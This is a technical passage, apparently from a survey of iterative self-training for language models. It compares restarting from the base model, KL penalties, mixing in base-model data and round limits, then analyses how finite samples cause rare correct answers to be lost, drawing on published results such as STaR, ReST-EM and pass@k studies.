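*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* includes a small comparison on language models in which the prior changes once. The experiments train models to summarize Reddit posts using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers while penalizing distance from a reference model. The reference was whichever model had generated the answers. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate against human-written summaries was 56.1% when the supervised starting model generated the answers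 and 59.3% when a model already trained with DPO did. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the same change lowered the win rate from 60.8% to 59.4%. The runs that started from the DPO model also had more total training, so the smaller model's gain may not come from the new reference.

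## Restarting each round from the base model

STaR and ReST-EM start every fine-tune from the original model, whereas ReST continues from the latest one.

A restart resets the model's parameters but not the training data, which the latest model generated. In its third round, for example, ReST-EM fine-tunes the original PaLM 2 model on solutions from the second round's model, and those solutions already reflect two rounds of selection.

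### Why the restart changes nothing under exact fit

If the model fits the reweighted distribution exactly, it reaches the same policy whether training restarts from the base model or continues from the previous round's model. The effects of repeated selection therefore compound only through the training data.

Weighting the four answers by reward makes D 65% of the training data in the tenth round. A model that fits these data exactly will answer D 65% of the time, whether it started from the ninth round's policy or from the base model. Restarting from the base model only gives it more to learn, because the tenth round's policy is 3.09 nats from the base model and 0.013 nats from the ninth round's policy.

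In STaR, changes appear to carry over from one round to the next through the training data. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that later rationales became less and less like the worked examples the model had started with, even though every fine-tune began from the original model. Keeping those examples in the prompt during sampling seemed to reduce this drift greatly.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's behavior passes from round to round through the data alone, without any selection. They gave a model an artificial trait, such as a mystical and effusive tone, and sampled its answers to requests for advice. They then fine-tuned the original model on those answers, sampled new answers from the result, and repeated the process, starting from the original model each time. With enough examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion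 parameters kept the mystical tone for at least 20 rounds despite these resets. The trait didn't grow stronger, which is what the exact theory predicts when every answer has the same weight.

### When training covers only part of the way

Fine-tuning often stops early, which leaves the new model somewhere between its starting point and the training data. A simple way to describe this is a geometric mix with share a on the new data:

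π_{t+1} ∝ (starting model)^(1−a) · (π_t · w)^a

When a = 1, the formula describes an exact fit. It would also hold for a < 1 if the model were a table with one adjustable score per answer and training moved every score the same fraction a of the way to its target. Real training moves some scores faster than others, so the formula is an idealization.

Suppose the current policy is proportional to π_0·w^e. The exponent e then counts how many exact rounds of selection the policy contains. If the next fine-tune restarts from π_0, the new exponent is

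e′ = a(e + 1)

If it continues from π_t, the new exponent is

e′ = e + a

With restarts, the exponent converges to a/(1−a), the value at which e′ = e. For a = 0.5, it goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1, so the whole loop never selects more strongly than one exact round. Continuing from the previous round's model instead adds 0.5 to the exponent every round, without limit. The table shows the exponent and D's probability when the weight equals the reward.

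| Rounds | Restart, a = 0.5 | Continue, a = 0.5 | Restart, a = 0.9 | Continue, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (D 1.7%) | 0.5 (D 1.7%) | 0.9 (D 2.4%) | 0.9 (D 2.4%) |
| 5 | 0.97 (D 2.6%) | 2.5 (D 8.0%) | 3.7 (D 15%) | 4.5 (D 20%) |
| 10 | 1.0 (D 2.6%) | 5 (D 24%) | 5.9 (D 31%) | 9 (D 58%) |
| 20 | 1.0 (D 2.6%) | 10 (D 65%) | 7.9 (D 49%) | 18 (D 95%) |
| Limit | 1 (D 2.6%) | no limit (D 100%) | 9 (D 58%) | no limit (D 100%) |

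In this model, restarting each round and training incompletely makes the loop converge to the best policy for the reward ln w with a KL penalty of strength β = (1−a)/a. The trainer sets β only indirectly, through the learning rate, the number of training steps and the amount of data, and β is very sensitive to these when training is nearly complete. Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the limit from the equivalent of 9 exact rounds to the equivalent of 99.

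If restarting slows the exponent's growth only weakly, the effect is also hard to detect in a short experiment. With a = 0.9, the exponents after three rounds are 2.4 with restarts and 2.7 without. Most published loops run for only a few rounds, so the two methods could produce similar results in that time and still diverge later.

### Training for longer in each round

In STaR, this brake weakened over time. The first fine-tune usually lasted 40 steps, and Zelikman and colleagues made each later one 20% longer. On GSM8K, they stopped the increase at the 30th round, when a fine-tune took 7,912 steps, almost 200 times as many as the first. Longer training brings the model closer to the new data, so a rises toward 1.

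Suppose 40 steps cover half the distance and every further 40 steps cover half of what remains. If each fine-tune lasted 40 steps, the exponent would never pass 1. With 20% more steps each round, it reaches 5.2 after ten rounds and then grows by nearly one per round, almost as fast as under exact fit. A practical reason to lengthen the training is that a restarted model has to relearn everything that earlier rounds gained. On the addition task with hints, the number of steps grew more slowly, starting at 300 and increasing by 20 per round, so it only doubled by the 16th round.

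The exponent on w doesn't directly describe STaR or ReST-EM, because a right-or-wrong filter has the same effect at any positive exponent. Incomplete training on filtered data is easier to picture as an ordinary average of the starting model and the kept answers. Suppose the base model is right 40% of the time and each round of training moves the model halfway toward the kept answers. Restarting from the base model gives 70% accuracy after every round, because each round averages the same base model with answers that are all correct. Continuing from the previous round's model gives 70%, then 85%, then 92.5%. Longer training within each round raises accuracy in both cases.

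Even with restarts, a low sampling temperature can make sharpening compound in a filtered loop. With a geometric mix and a temperature of T, each restarted round changes the exponent on the base model's probabilities from s to (1 − a) + a·s/T, where s = 1 means no sharpening. At T = 0.7, the temperature in ReST-EM, the exponent settles at 1.75 if a = 0.5 but grows without limit if a is 0.7 or more. If training continues from the latest model instead, the exponent grows without limit for every positive a.

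The prediction of endless growth can also fail. RAFT starts each round from its latest model, yet its reward leveled off after 10 to 18 rounds. Limited samples, a fixed set of prompts and a network that can't represent every distribution can all stop the growth the formula predicts.

### What happens on other tasks

The usual reason for restarting is to prevent overfitting. Zelikman and colleagues give this reason for STaR but don't test it. Singh and colleagues also want to limit drift from the base model, so that the trained model doesn't become too specialized.

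Restarting from the base model can help even if the model fits its training data exactly. Many sets of parameters can produce the same answers on the training prompts, but the resulting models may behave differently on other prompts. Restarting keeps unintended changes in behavior on those other prompts from building up over successive rounds.

Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on PaLM 2-S*, a version of PaLM 2 for code. Restarting and continuing gave similar results on APPS, the source of the training problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, which was not used in training. This is the most relevant comparison for a reward-filtered loop, though it covers only one model and one training task. ReST-EM's accuracy still fell on both benchmarks in the second round, so restarting didn't fully prevent overfitting.

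ReST-EM was also tested for damage to general abilities on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater. Neither the model trained on MATH nor the one trained on APPS got much worse on any task. When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the MATH model beat the base model, and the APPS model improved slightly. With direct answers, all three performed about equally. These results are reassuring about ReST-EM, but they don't show that restarting prevented damage, because the test included no model trained without restarts.

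*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) tests two rounds of a baseline labeled ReST-EM, but this version continues from the previous round's model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 33.5% on MATH but fell from 27.3% to 25.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 26.3% to 21.7% on hard Chinese exam questions. This looks like the specialization that restarting is meant to prevent. However, a Mistral model got worse at MATH and much better at the Chinese exam. Without a restarted version of either model for comparison, the cause remains unclear.

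### Direct comparisons since 2025

Few experiments change only the starting point. *Self-Error-Instruct* (2025) comes fairly close, but its training data came from GPT-4o, which wrote new problems in each of three rounds based on a smaller model's mistakes. The best 500 examples from each round became training data. One version of the smaller model trained on each batch in turn, while the other started from the original parameters and trained once on all 1,500 examples.

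| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Continued | Restarted, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 77.56 | 78.09 | 79.76 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.36 | 27.62 | 28.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 57.92 | 87.79 | 87.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 50.52 | 59.18 | 61.28 |
| Mathstral, GSM8K | 80.67 | 81.96 | 82.87 |
| Mathstral, MATH | 52.58 | 48.02 | 53.70 |

The restarted version did better in five of the six comparisons. On MATH, continued training left Mathstral worse than before. Overfitting to small batches is the likely explanation, but the restarted version was also trained on all the data at once, which may account for much of its advantage.

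Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, found a smaller difference when training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to write in the style of particular users. They ran one round of self-training from the base model and another from a version already trained on reasoning examples. The second run reached 96% of the first's performance on average. They conclude that starting from the base model lets the model learn new ways of reasoning more freely. But the reasoning examples came from a larger model, so the result may not apply to a model trained only on its own answers.

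The cleanest test of amplification uses DPO, the preference-training method from the previous section. In the main version, Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew stronger under a wide range of settings when each round continued from the last, sometimes until they reached an extreme. Restarting each round from the base model mostly stopped this growth. The one exception was a constant learning rate combined with a large dataset, where the growth stopped only after the second round.

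This fits the partial-training model, but restarting from the original model also reset the reference for DPO's penalty to that model, because Roe and colleagues used each round's starting model as the reference.

A restart would also fail to stop the growth if DPO fitted its data exactly. The ratio π_t/π_0 measures how much more often an answer appears as the preferred one than as the rejected one. An exact fit multiplies the reference model's probabilities by this ratio raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, one of the values in the experiments, restarting would raise the ratio to the tenth power every round, and the trait would grow extremely fast. The restarted runs stayed stable, which suggests that training stopped well short of an exact fit.

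*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) compared a restarted loop with PPO on small models pretrained on several styles of mathematical solution. Each round of the loop trained the base model on distinct correct solutions from the latest model. PPO quickly made the models write in a single style. With the loop, the models shifted toward one style more slowly and also learned less. In one case, the loop was still below 45% on GSM8K after three rounds, while PPO reached almost 60%.

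Zhao and colleagues suggest that restarting slowed the change and may help preserve diversity. However, PPO also samples far more often, and a correctness filter preserves the relative proportions of correct answers with or without restarting if the model fits the filtered samples exactly. A loop that continued training from its latest model would have separated these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

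*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) instead varies the source of the training signal. Its method trains a model to imitate a teacher, which is a copy of the model with lessons from earlier attempts in its prompt. Replacing the original teacher with the latest model after each pass through the data raised the score on the target conversations from 80.0 to 80.7. But accuracy on IFEval, a separate instruction-following test, dropped to 74.9%, compared with 83.5% for the base model. Adding general prompts with the original model as the teacher raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9% without lowering the target score.

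## Holding the loop near the base model: penalties, mixed data and round limits

Restarting each fine-tune from the base model limits drift from it only if training stops before fitting the filtered data exactly. A KL penalty toward the base model works even when the fit is exact, and so does mixing base-model samples into every round's training data. The simplest option is to stop after a few rounds.

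### A penalty toward the base model

Suppose each round maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0) − α KL(π‖π_t)

where β sets the penalty for leaving the base model and α the penalty for leaving the latest policy. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, as in the derivation with a single penalty, gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_0^c · π_t^(1−c) · exp(r/(α+β)), with c = β/(α+β)

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same form for conversations, replacing r with the value of the whole continuation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the method as magnetic mirror descent, with the fixed policy as the "magnet".

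At a fixed point, π_{t+1} and π_t are the same policy π. Moving π_t to the left-hand side leaves π^c ∝ π_0^c · exp(r/(α+β)), and raising both sides to the power 1/c gives

π ∝ π_0 exp(r/β)

This is the fixed target from earlier, and α has dropped out of it. The penalty toward the latest policy affects only the speed. If the loop starts at the base model, every policy along the way has the form π_0·exp(s_t·r), where

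s_{t+1} = (α s_t + 1) / (α + β)

If β is positive, s_t approaches 1/β, and each round multiplies the remaining gap by α/(α+β). If β = 0, s_t grows by 1/α each round without limit. The table shows D's probability in both cases.

| Rounds | α = 4, β = 0 | α = 4, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 13% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 51% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 94% | 8.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 8.8% |

Doubling α in the first column would only double the number of rounds needed to reach each value.

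A trainer who fine-tunes on weighted samples from π_t can apply both penalties by giving each sample the weight exp(r/(α+β))·(π_0/π_t)^c. This is a softened version of the importance weight in the section on fixed targets. With α = 4 and β = 1, the factor of 1/145 in that section's 500-token example becomes its fifth root, about 1/2.7, so a batch gives a much less noisy estimate. The loop still reaches the same target but takes more rounds.

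Penalizing distance from the base model lowers the reward the policy reaches. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the mean reward stops at 2.20. Lowering β to 0.2 raises it to 3.94 but leaves the policy 4.25 nats from the base model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that getting within ε of the maximum reward requires a β of about the same size as ε.

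They also show that such a weak anchor may not protect the policy during training. In their example, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Policy-gradient training with exact gradients steadily raises the mean reward, but the best answer first becomes exponentially rare. Learning nearly stops, and the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has become rare. The exact EM loop avoids this because the best answer's weight is never below the mean weight, so its probability never falls.

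Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong but repeatedly resetting its reference to the latest policy. If training reaches a certain accuracy in every round, then on most prompts the model always gives the best answers at least half as often as the base model did. But resetting the reference also removes the limit on total drift. Huang and colleagues list ProRL and DeepSeek's versions of GRPO among the methods that reset the reference. A published method can therefore include a KL penalty without limiting how far the model drifts from the base model.

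### Mixing base samples into the training data

Suppose a share a of each round's training data comes from the base model and the rest from the latest policy, reweighted as usual. With exact fit,

π_{t+1} = a π_0 + (1 − a) π_t w / M_t

where M_t is the mean weight under π_t. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π and solving for π gives

π(y) = a π_0(y) / [1 − (1 − a) w(y)/M]

M is the number that makes these probabilities sum to 1, and it is also the mean weight at the fixed point. For the four answers with half base data and weights equal to rewards, M is 2.07 and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.29, 0.16 and 0.15. The policy is then 0.33 nats from the base model, but it produces D fifteen times as often. It approaches the fixed point slowly, and D is still below 9% after ten rounds.

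The formula can be expanded as a sum:

π = a π_0 · [1 + (1−a)w/M + ((1−a)w/M)² + …]

The first term is fresh base data, the second is base data after one round of selection, the third after two, and so on. In the example, the first three terms contribute 50%, 18% and 8% of the final policy, and nearly a quarter comes from outputs that have passed three or more rounds of selection. D is common in that last group, which explains why it gains so much even though half the data never change.

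With a right-or-wrong filter, mixing has a simpler drawback. If the base model is right 20% of the time and supplies half the data unfiltered, accuracy stops rising at 60%, because every round's data includes the base model's mistakes. Filtering the base samples too would avoid this. The filtered samples would still keep every correct answer above a minimum probability when low-temperature sampling would otherwise push its probability toward zero.

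### Kingman's model of selection and mutation

The mixing equation appeared in population genetics decades earlier. Kingman (1978), in *A simple model for the balance between selection and mutation*, studied a large population in which fitter individuals leave more offspring and a fixed share of each generation mutates. Each mutant's fitness is drawn from the same distribution, independently of its parent's fitness. Fitness corresponds to the weight w, the mutation rate to a, and the mutants' distribution to π_0.

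*Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities* (Yuan, 2020) restates Kingman's theorem. Let h be the highest fitness in the starting population, and take the average of 1/(1 − w/h) over the mutants. If this average is at least 1/a, the population converges to the formula above. If it is smaller, the formula leaves some probability unaccounted for, which accumulates at h. This is called *condensation*.

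If the base model gives the top-scoring outputs any probability, the average is infinite, so the four-answer example always converges to the formula. Condensation can occur only if outputs become increasingly rare near the top weight and none have exactly that weight. Suppose weights run from 0 to 1 and the base model's density falls linearly to zero at 1, so that only one in 10,000 of its outputs has a weight above 0.99. The average is then 2, and probability piles up near weight 1 whenever base data make up less than half of the mix. With 30% base data, the weights of 40% of the model's outputs approach 1 over repeated rounds.

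*Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (Dereich and Mörters, 2012) describes how the pile forms when the starting population has fewer members near the highest fitness than the mutants do. After n rounds, the pile lies within a distance of order 1/n of the highest fitness.

Similarly, with a finite list of answers, a rare answer can become common even when base data is mixed in. Suppose D starts at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, and C makes up the difference. With half base data and reward weighting, D still ends at about 10%, whereas a KL penalty with β = 1 would hold it near one in 100,000. D would need roughly a hundred exact rounds to become common, so this matters little for a short loop.

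Added data can also remove the model's best answers if the data come from somewhere other than the starting model. Suppose the added data are human answers that all have a reward of 3, while the model sometimes gives D, which has a reward of 4. If 20% of the data are human answers, D settles at 20%. If 30% are, D disappears, because each round the human answers reduce its share by more than selection raises it.

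### Guarantees when users choose among K samples

Ferbach and colleagues analyze mixed training data in their model of user choice, where a user picks one of K samples. The trainer adds λ user-picked examples for every reference example, so reference examples make up a fraction a = 1/(1 + λ) of the data. The reference examples can be real data or the initial model's output. The guarantees below assume the loop starts from the reference distribution.

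One of their theorems limits drift. User choice can multiply an output's probability by at most K in one round. Suppose no output is more than R times as likely as it was under the base model. After the next round, the limit is a + (1 − a)KR. This is no larger than R if R = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), so the limit then holds in every later round as well. It follows that

KL(π_t‖π_0) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

The theorem requires λ to be below 1/(K − 1), so with K = 4 samples per choice, reference data must make up more than 75% of the mix. If λ = 0.2, no output can become more than 2.5 times as likely, and the KL divergence stays below 0.92 nats.

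The same argument applies to a filter that keeps the top fraction q of the latest model's outputs, with 1/q in place of K. If the trainer keeps the top half each round and 60% of the training data are base-model samples, no output can become more than three times as likely as it was under the base model, however many rounds the loop runs. This is the same kind of bound that a single quantilizer gives.

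A second theorem guarantees an improvement over the base model. In every round,

E_{π_t}[e^r] ≥ E_{π_0}[e^r] + [λ/(1 + λ)³] · [(K − 1)/K] · Var_{π_0}(e^r)/e^{r*}

where r* is the highest reward the base model can reach. For the four answers with K = 4 and λ = 0.2, this promises a rise of only 0.08 in the mean of e^r, which starts at 6.20. The actual rise in the limit is about 0.86. Even so, the mean reward goes from 1.51 to just 1.6, because five-sixths of the data are base samples.

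A simpler bound holds for any K, any λ and any reward. The base samples alone give each output at least 1/(1 + λ) of its original probability, so

KL(π_0‖π_t) ≤ ln(1 + λ)

This is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, and at λ = 0.2 it is at most 0.18 nats. It limits how much of the base model's behavior can disappear, but not how common a rare output can become.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove that the mixed loop converges to a single fixed point when λ is below 1/(K − 1). Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most Kλ/(1 + λ), which is two-thirds at K = 4 and λ = 0.2. They leave open whether the loop converges for larger λ when K is finite. For unlimited K, they obtain the fixed-point formula above, with exp(r) as the weight and a condition like Kingman's.

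They also show that with enough base data mixed in, a small error in the reward changes the limit only slightly. Without base data, if C and D had rewards of 3.99 and 4, raising C's reward by 0.02 would switch the limit from always D to always C.

Without a reference, the outcome can depend even more on the starting point if the model also changes what users want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that in this case an output can become the only one left if it starts with a large enough advantage in both how often the model produces it and how well it matches users' tastes. The paper also gives conditions under which the model and the preferences both converge when each round includes reference data.

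### The image experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested mixing on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the user-selection experiments. The two runs described earlier trained only on generated images, and their class proportions became increasingly unequal. A third run again rewarded the classifier's confidence but set λ to 1/2, so that real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data. In this run, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before leveling off.

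Ferbach and colleagues also tracked FID, a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. FID rose sharply in both runs without real data and changed much less in the third. They attribute most of the rise to the unequal classes, not to worse pictures. Precision, which estimates the share of generated images that look realistic, went up in all three runs.

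The limit on KL(π_t‖π_0) probably doesn't explain this stability. With λ = 1/2, that limit applies only if users choose between two images (K = 2), and keeping 2,500 images out of 50,000 suggests a much larger K. The simpler bound applies under exact fit and keeps every class at or above two-thirds of its original 10%. That bound would still have allowed one class to grow to 40%, so the run was more stable than the theory guarantees.

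Real data give less protection when some users are trying to do harm. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If the attackers' preferences conflict with those of ordinary users, mixing in real data no longer guarantees that the model improves on the original data. The base samples still limit the loss. With λ = 1/2, the average of any non-negative quality measure stays at or above two-thirds of its original value.

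### Drift without an anchor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that a model drifts less when it trains on its own answers than on outside ones, even without a penalty for moving away from the base model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robotics model to pick up a can. Some runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others used supervised fine-tuning on answers from an outside source. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, the GRPO runs kept nearly all of the model's earlier abilities, while the supervised runs lost much more.

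Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the model on only the correct answers among its own fresh samples, which is the filtering loop with very short rounds. On the chemistry questions, this preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that learned from right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. GRPO's advantage therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

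A lemma in the same paper helps explain the result. Filtering a distribution for correctness produces the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. That divergence can still be large. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a model that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the base model on that problem.

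Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_0‖π), measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. Lambert recommends it as a practical estimate of forgetting because it needs no data from older tasks, but quotes only the 96% figure. Mixing in base data keeps this divergence below ln(1 + λ), so it is a promising way to reduce forgetting, though the experiments did not test it.

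### A budget of rounds

A trainer can also cap the number of rounds. The limits on the increase in each round multiply across rounds, so to keep every increase below tenfold, a trainer could run three rounds of best-of-2 but only one of best-of-8.

With exponential weights, limiting the number of rounds can produce the same policy as a KL penalty toward the base model, but if training continues, only the loop with the penalty stays at that policy.

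Loops published in 2025 and 2026 tend to be short. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* and the fine-tuning runs for BRiTE used one round, the ReST-RL comparison used two, and Chaudhry and the study of easy-to-hard curricula used three. *Better, Faster* and the comparison of hinted samplers used up to five. By contrast, STaR ran for more than 30 rounds on GSM8K in 2022. Most of the recent loops are research experiments, so they provide little evidence about what large developers do.

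Selection can be strong even with few rounds. Five exact rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to picking the best of 32,768 samples, although real training transfers only part of that selection to the model.

A trainer can end the loop when the reward on held-out prompts stops rising, rather than fix the number of rounds in advance. This guards against the kind of overfitting that ReST-EM showed in its second round on APPS.

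Stopping based on a validation score does not guard against a wrong reward, because the score uses the same reward. Suppose D is worthless and its reward of 4 is a mistake. With reward weighting, the average true value rises from 1.47 to 2.10 in the fourth round, then falls to 1.03 by the tenth. The measured reward rises every round, from 1.51 to 3.63, so the validation score would give the trainer no reason to stop at round four. Detecting the decline would require a separate measure, such as new human ratings.

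### The same reward by three routes

The table compares settings that all give the four answers a mean reward of about 2.2. The last column shows how often the model would answer D if the reward model mistakenly scored D at 40 instead of 4 and the trainer left the settings unchanged.

| | A | B | C | D | KL(π‖π_0) | KL(π_0‖π) | D if scored 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.31 | >99.9% |
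| 46% base data, weight r | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 52% |
| Two rounds, weight r | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 86% |

Mixing keeps more of the base model's usual answer, A, than the other methods do, but it also produces D most often. This makes it a good choice when forgetting is the main worry, but a poor one when rare, high-scoring outputs may be harmful. By definition, the KL penalty produces the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_0) for its mean reward. But the penalty trades distance against reward, so a large enough scoring error can outweigh it. With mixing, 46% of the training examples would still be ordinary base samples, regardless of the reward model's scores.

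A KL penalty needs the base model's probability for each sample, which is easy to compute for a language model but often hard for an image generator. Mixing data needs only stored samples. A round limit needs neither, but it gives no protection if someone later resumes training. With any of these methods, capping the reward at 4 before training would prevent the error in the last column, provided the trainer knows the highest genuine score.

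## Finite samples and the loss of rare answers

Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward-weighted regression reaches the optimum if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. With positive weights and exact updates, these probabilities stay above zero in every later policy. But in practice, each round uses a finite batch of samples, and an answer missing from the batch gets no weight, however high its reward would have been.

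The base model in the four-answer example answers D 1% of the time, so a batch of 50 samples contains no D with probability 0.99^50, or 0.61. If the new model fits that batch exactly, it gives D a probability of zero, and no later batch can contain it. The loop then converges to the best answer it sampled, which is usually C. In that case, the final model gives only C, and its mean reward is 3 instead of 4.

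D is most likely to be lost at the start. If a batch of 50 contains one D, weighting by reward raises D's share to about 5%, and the next batch has only about a 7% chance of containing no D.

Small batches do not reliably keep selection mild. A batch of 500 contains the rare answer, D, more than 99% of the time. Even with batches of 50, a trainer with many similar prompts would find D on 39% of the prompts.

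### Chance losses among equally good answers

Selection can't prevent an answer from being replaced by others with the same weight. Suppose a filter keeps both C and D, n samples pass it in each round, and the model fits them exactly. By chance, some batches contain a larger share of C than the model's distribution does, and the next round starts from the changed proportions. On average, the probability that two of the model's answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With ten samples kept per round, this average falls to 39% of its original value after nine rounds.

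Chance alone eventually leaves a single variant, as with genetic drift in a small population. Here, C remains in nine runs out of ten and D in the other. A right-or-wrong filter preserves the proportions of correct answers only if the batches are large.

The cross-entropy method has the same weakness, known as premature convergence. Its search for a bit string can settle on the wrong one. Smaller steps reduce this risk, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose each round moves the policy a fraction a of the way toward the selected samples. Until D appears in a batch, its probability shrinks by a factor of 1 − a per round, so finding it becomes steadily less likely. With N samples per round and a starting probability of p, the chance that D never appears is roughly

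exp(−Np/a)

For D and batches of 50, this is 0.61 with full steps, 0.37 with a = 0.5, and less than 0.01 with a = 0.1. Smaller steps help because the loop draws many more samples before the policy moves far.

### What shared parameters change

A language model almost never gives text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a lost answer is one that has become too rare to sample. Training on other prompts can bring it back. If D is an unusual solution method that the model uses 1% of the time, drawing 50 samples for each of 100 similar prompts will produce it about 50 times. If the model learns the method from those examples, it may start using it on prompts where it never appeared.

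The same sharing can also make a rare answer rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes how this happens in GRPO. A group of samples that are all wrong gives no learning signal, but updates from easier prompts still change the model's behavior on the hard prompt, usually by making its outputs less varied. If the rare correct answer isn't sampled soon enough, its probability may fall too low for sampling to find it. A filtering loop has the same problem.

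The table gives the chance that a batch contains no correct answer. GRPO often uses 8 samples per problem and ReST-EM used 32 on MATH, while researchers often test models with 256.

| Chance of a correct answer per sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% | <0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 73% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 77% |

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time usually counts as solved in a 256-sample test, but an eight-sample training batch seldom contains a correct answer to reinforce. Zhou predicts that training will do the most damage on problems like this, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a reasonable chance of solving within 256 attempts. A study of 3,000 prompts, repeated with three random seeds, found this pattern under GRPO.

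### Diversity from round to round

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran self-training loops on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using commonsense questions, mathematics and code. They first fine-tuned each model on the datasets' own answers. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers per problem from the latest model and trained it on the results. One version of the loop used only correct answers, and two others used DPO in some or all rounds.

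Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then leveled off or fell slightly. Trained only on correct answers, LLaMA-2-7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues also measured the diversity of Mistral-7B's answers by the variety of word sequences, the differences in meaning and, in mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds for both correct and incorrect answers.

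They then collected the problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first fine-tuned model did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from producing correct answers more often on problems that the first model could already solve in some attempts. This evidence is weak for the commonsense questions because they have five options, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The test also leaves out problems that the later model may have lost the ability to solve.

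Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds, with 32 samples per problem at temperature 1, and measured success on all the problems in their test set. The share of distinct equations dropped sharply when the filter checked only final answers. The share of problems with several different correct solutions among 32 samples rose and then declined, while pass@32 ended close to that of a model trained only on the original solutions. The table compares several methods, including B-STaR, which adjusts its sampling temperature and reward threshold between rounds.

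| MATH (%) | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | At least 4 different correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| ReST-EM | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Loop with frequent resampling | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Same, plus a reward model that scores each step | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR, with the same reward model | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

The loop with frequent resampling solved fewer problems at least once than training on the original solutions did, but it solved more problems in at least four ways. It seems to have improved on problems that the model already solved fairly often and lost some that it solved rarely. Scoring each step raised pass@32 by 5.4 points while barely changing pass@1, so this loss depends partly on the filter. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the final answer favors similar lines of reasoning.

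### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence of lost answers comes from online reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the starting models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

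With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. The pattern was the same for code, where a program has to pass a set of tests, so guessing rarely works.

They also raised the number of training samples per problem from 8 to 32, which improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. In another test, they sampled from the trained model at a higher temperature so that its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This also helped a little but did not close the gap. One would expect this if training had made some correct answers so rare that a moderate increase in temperature could not recover them.

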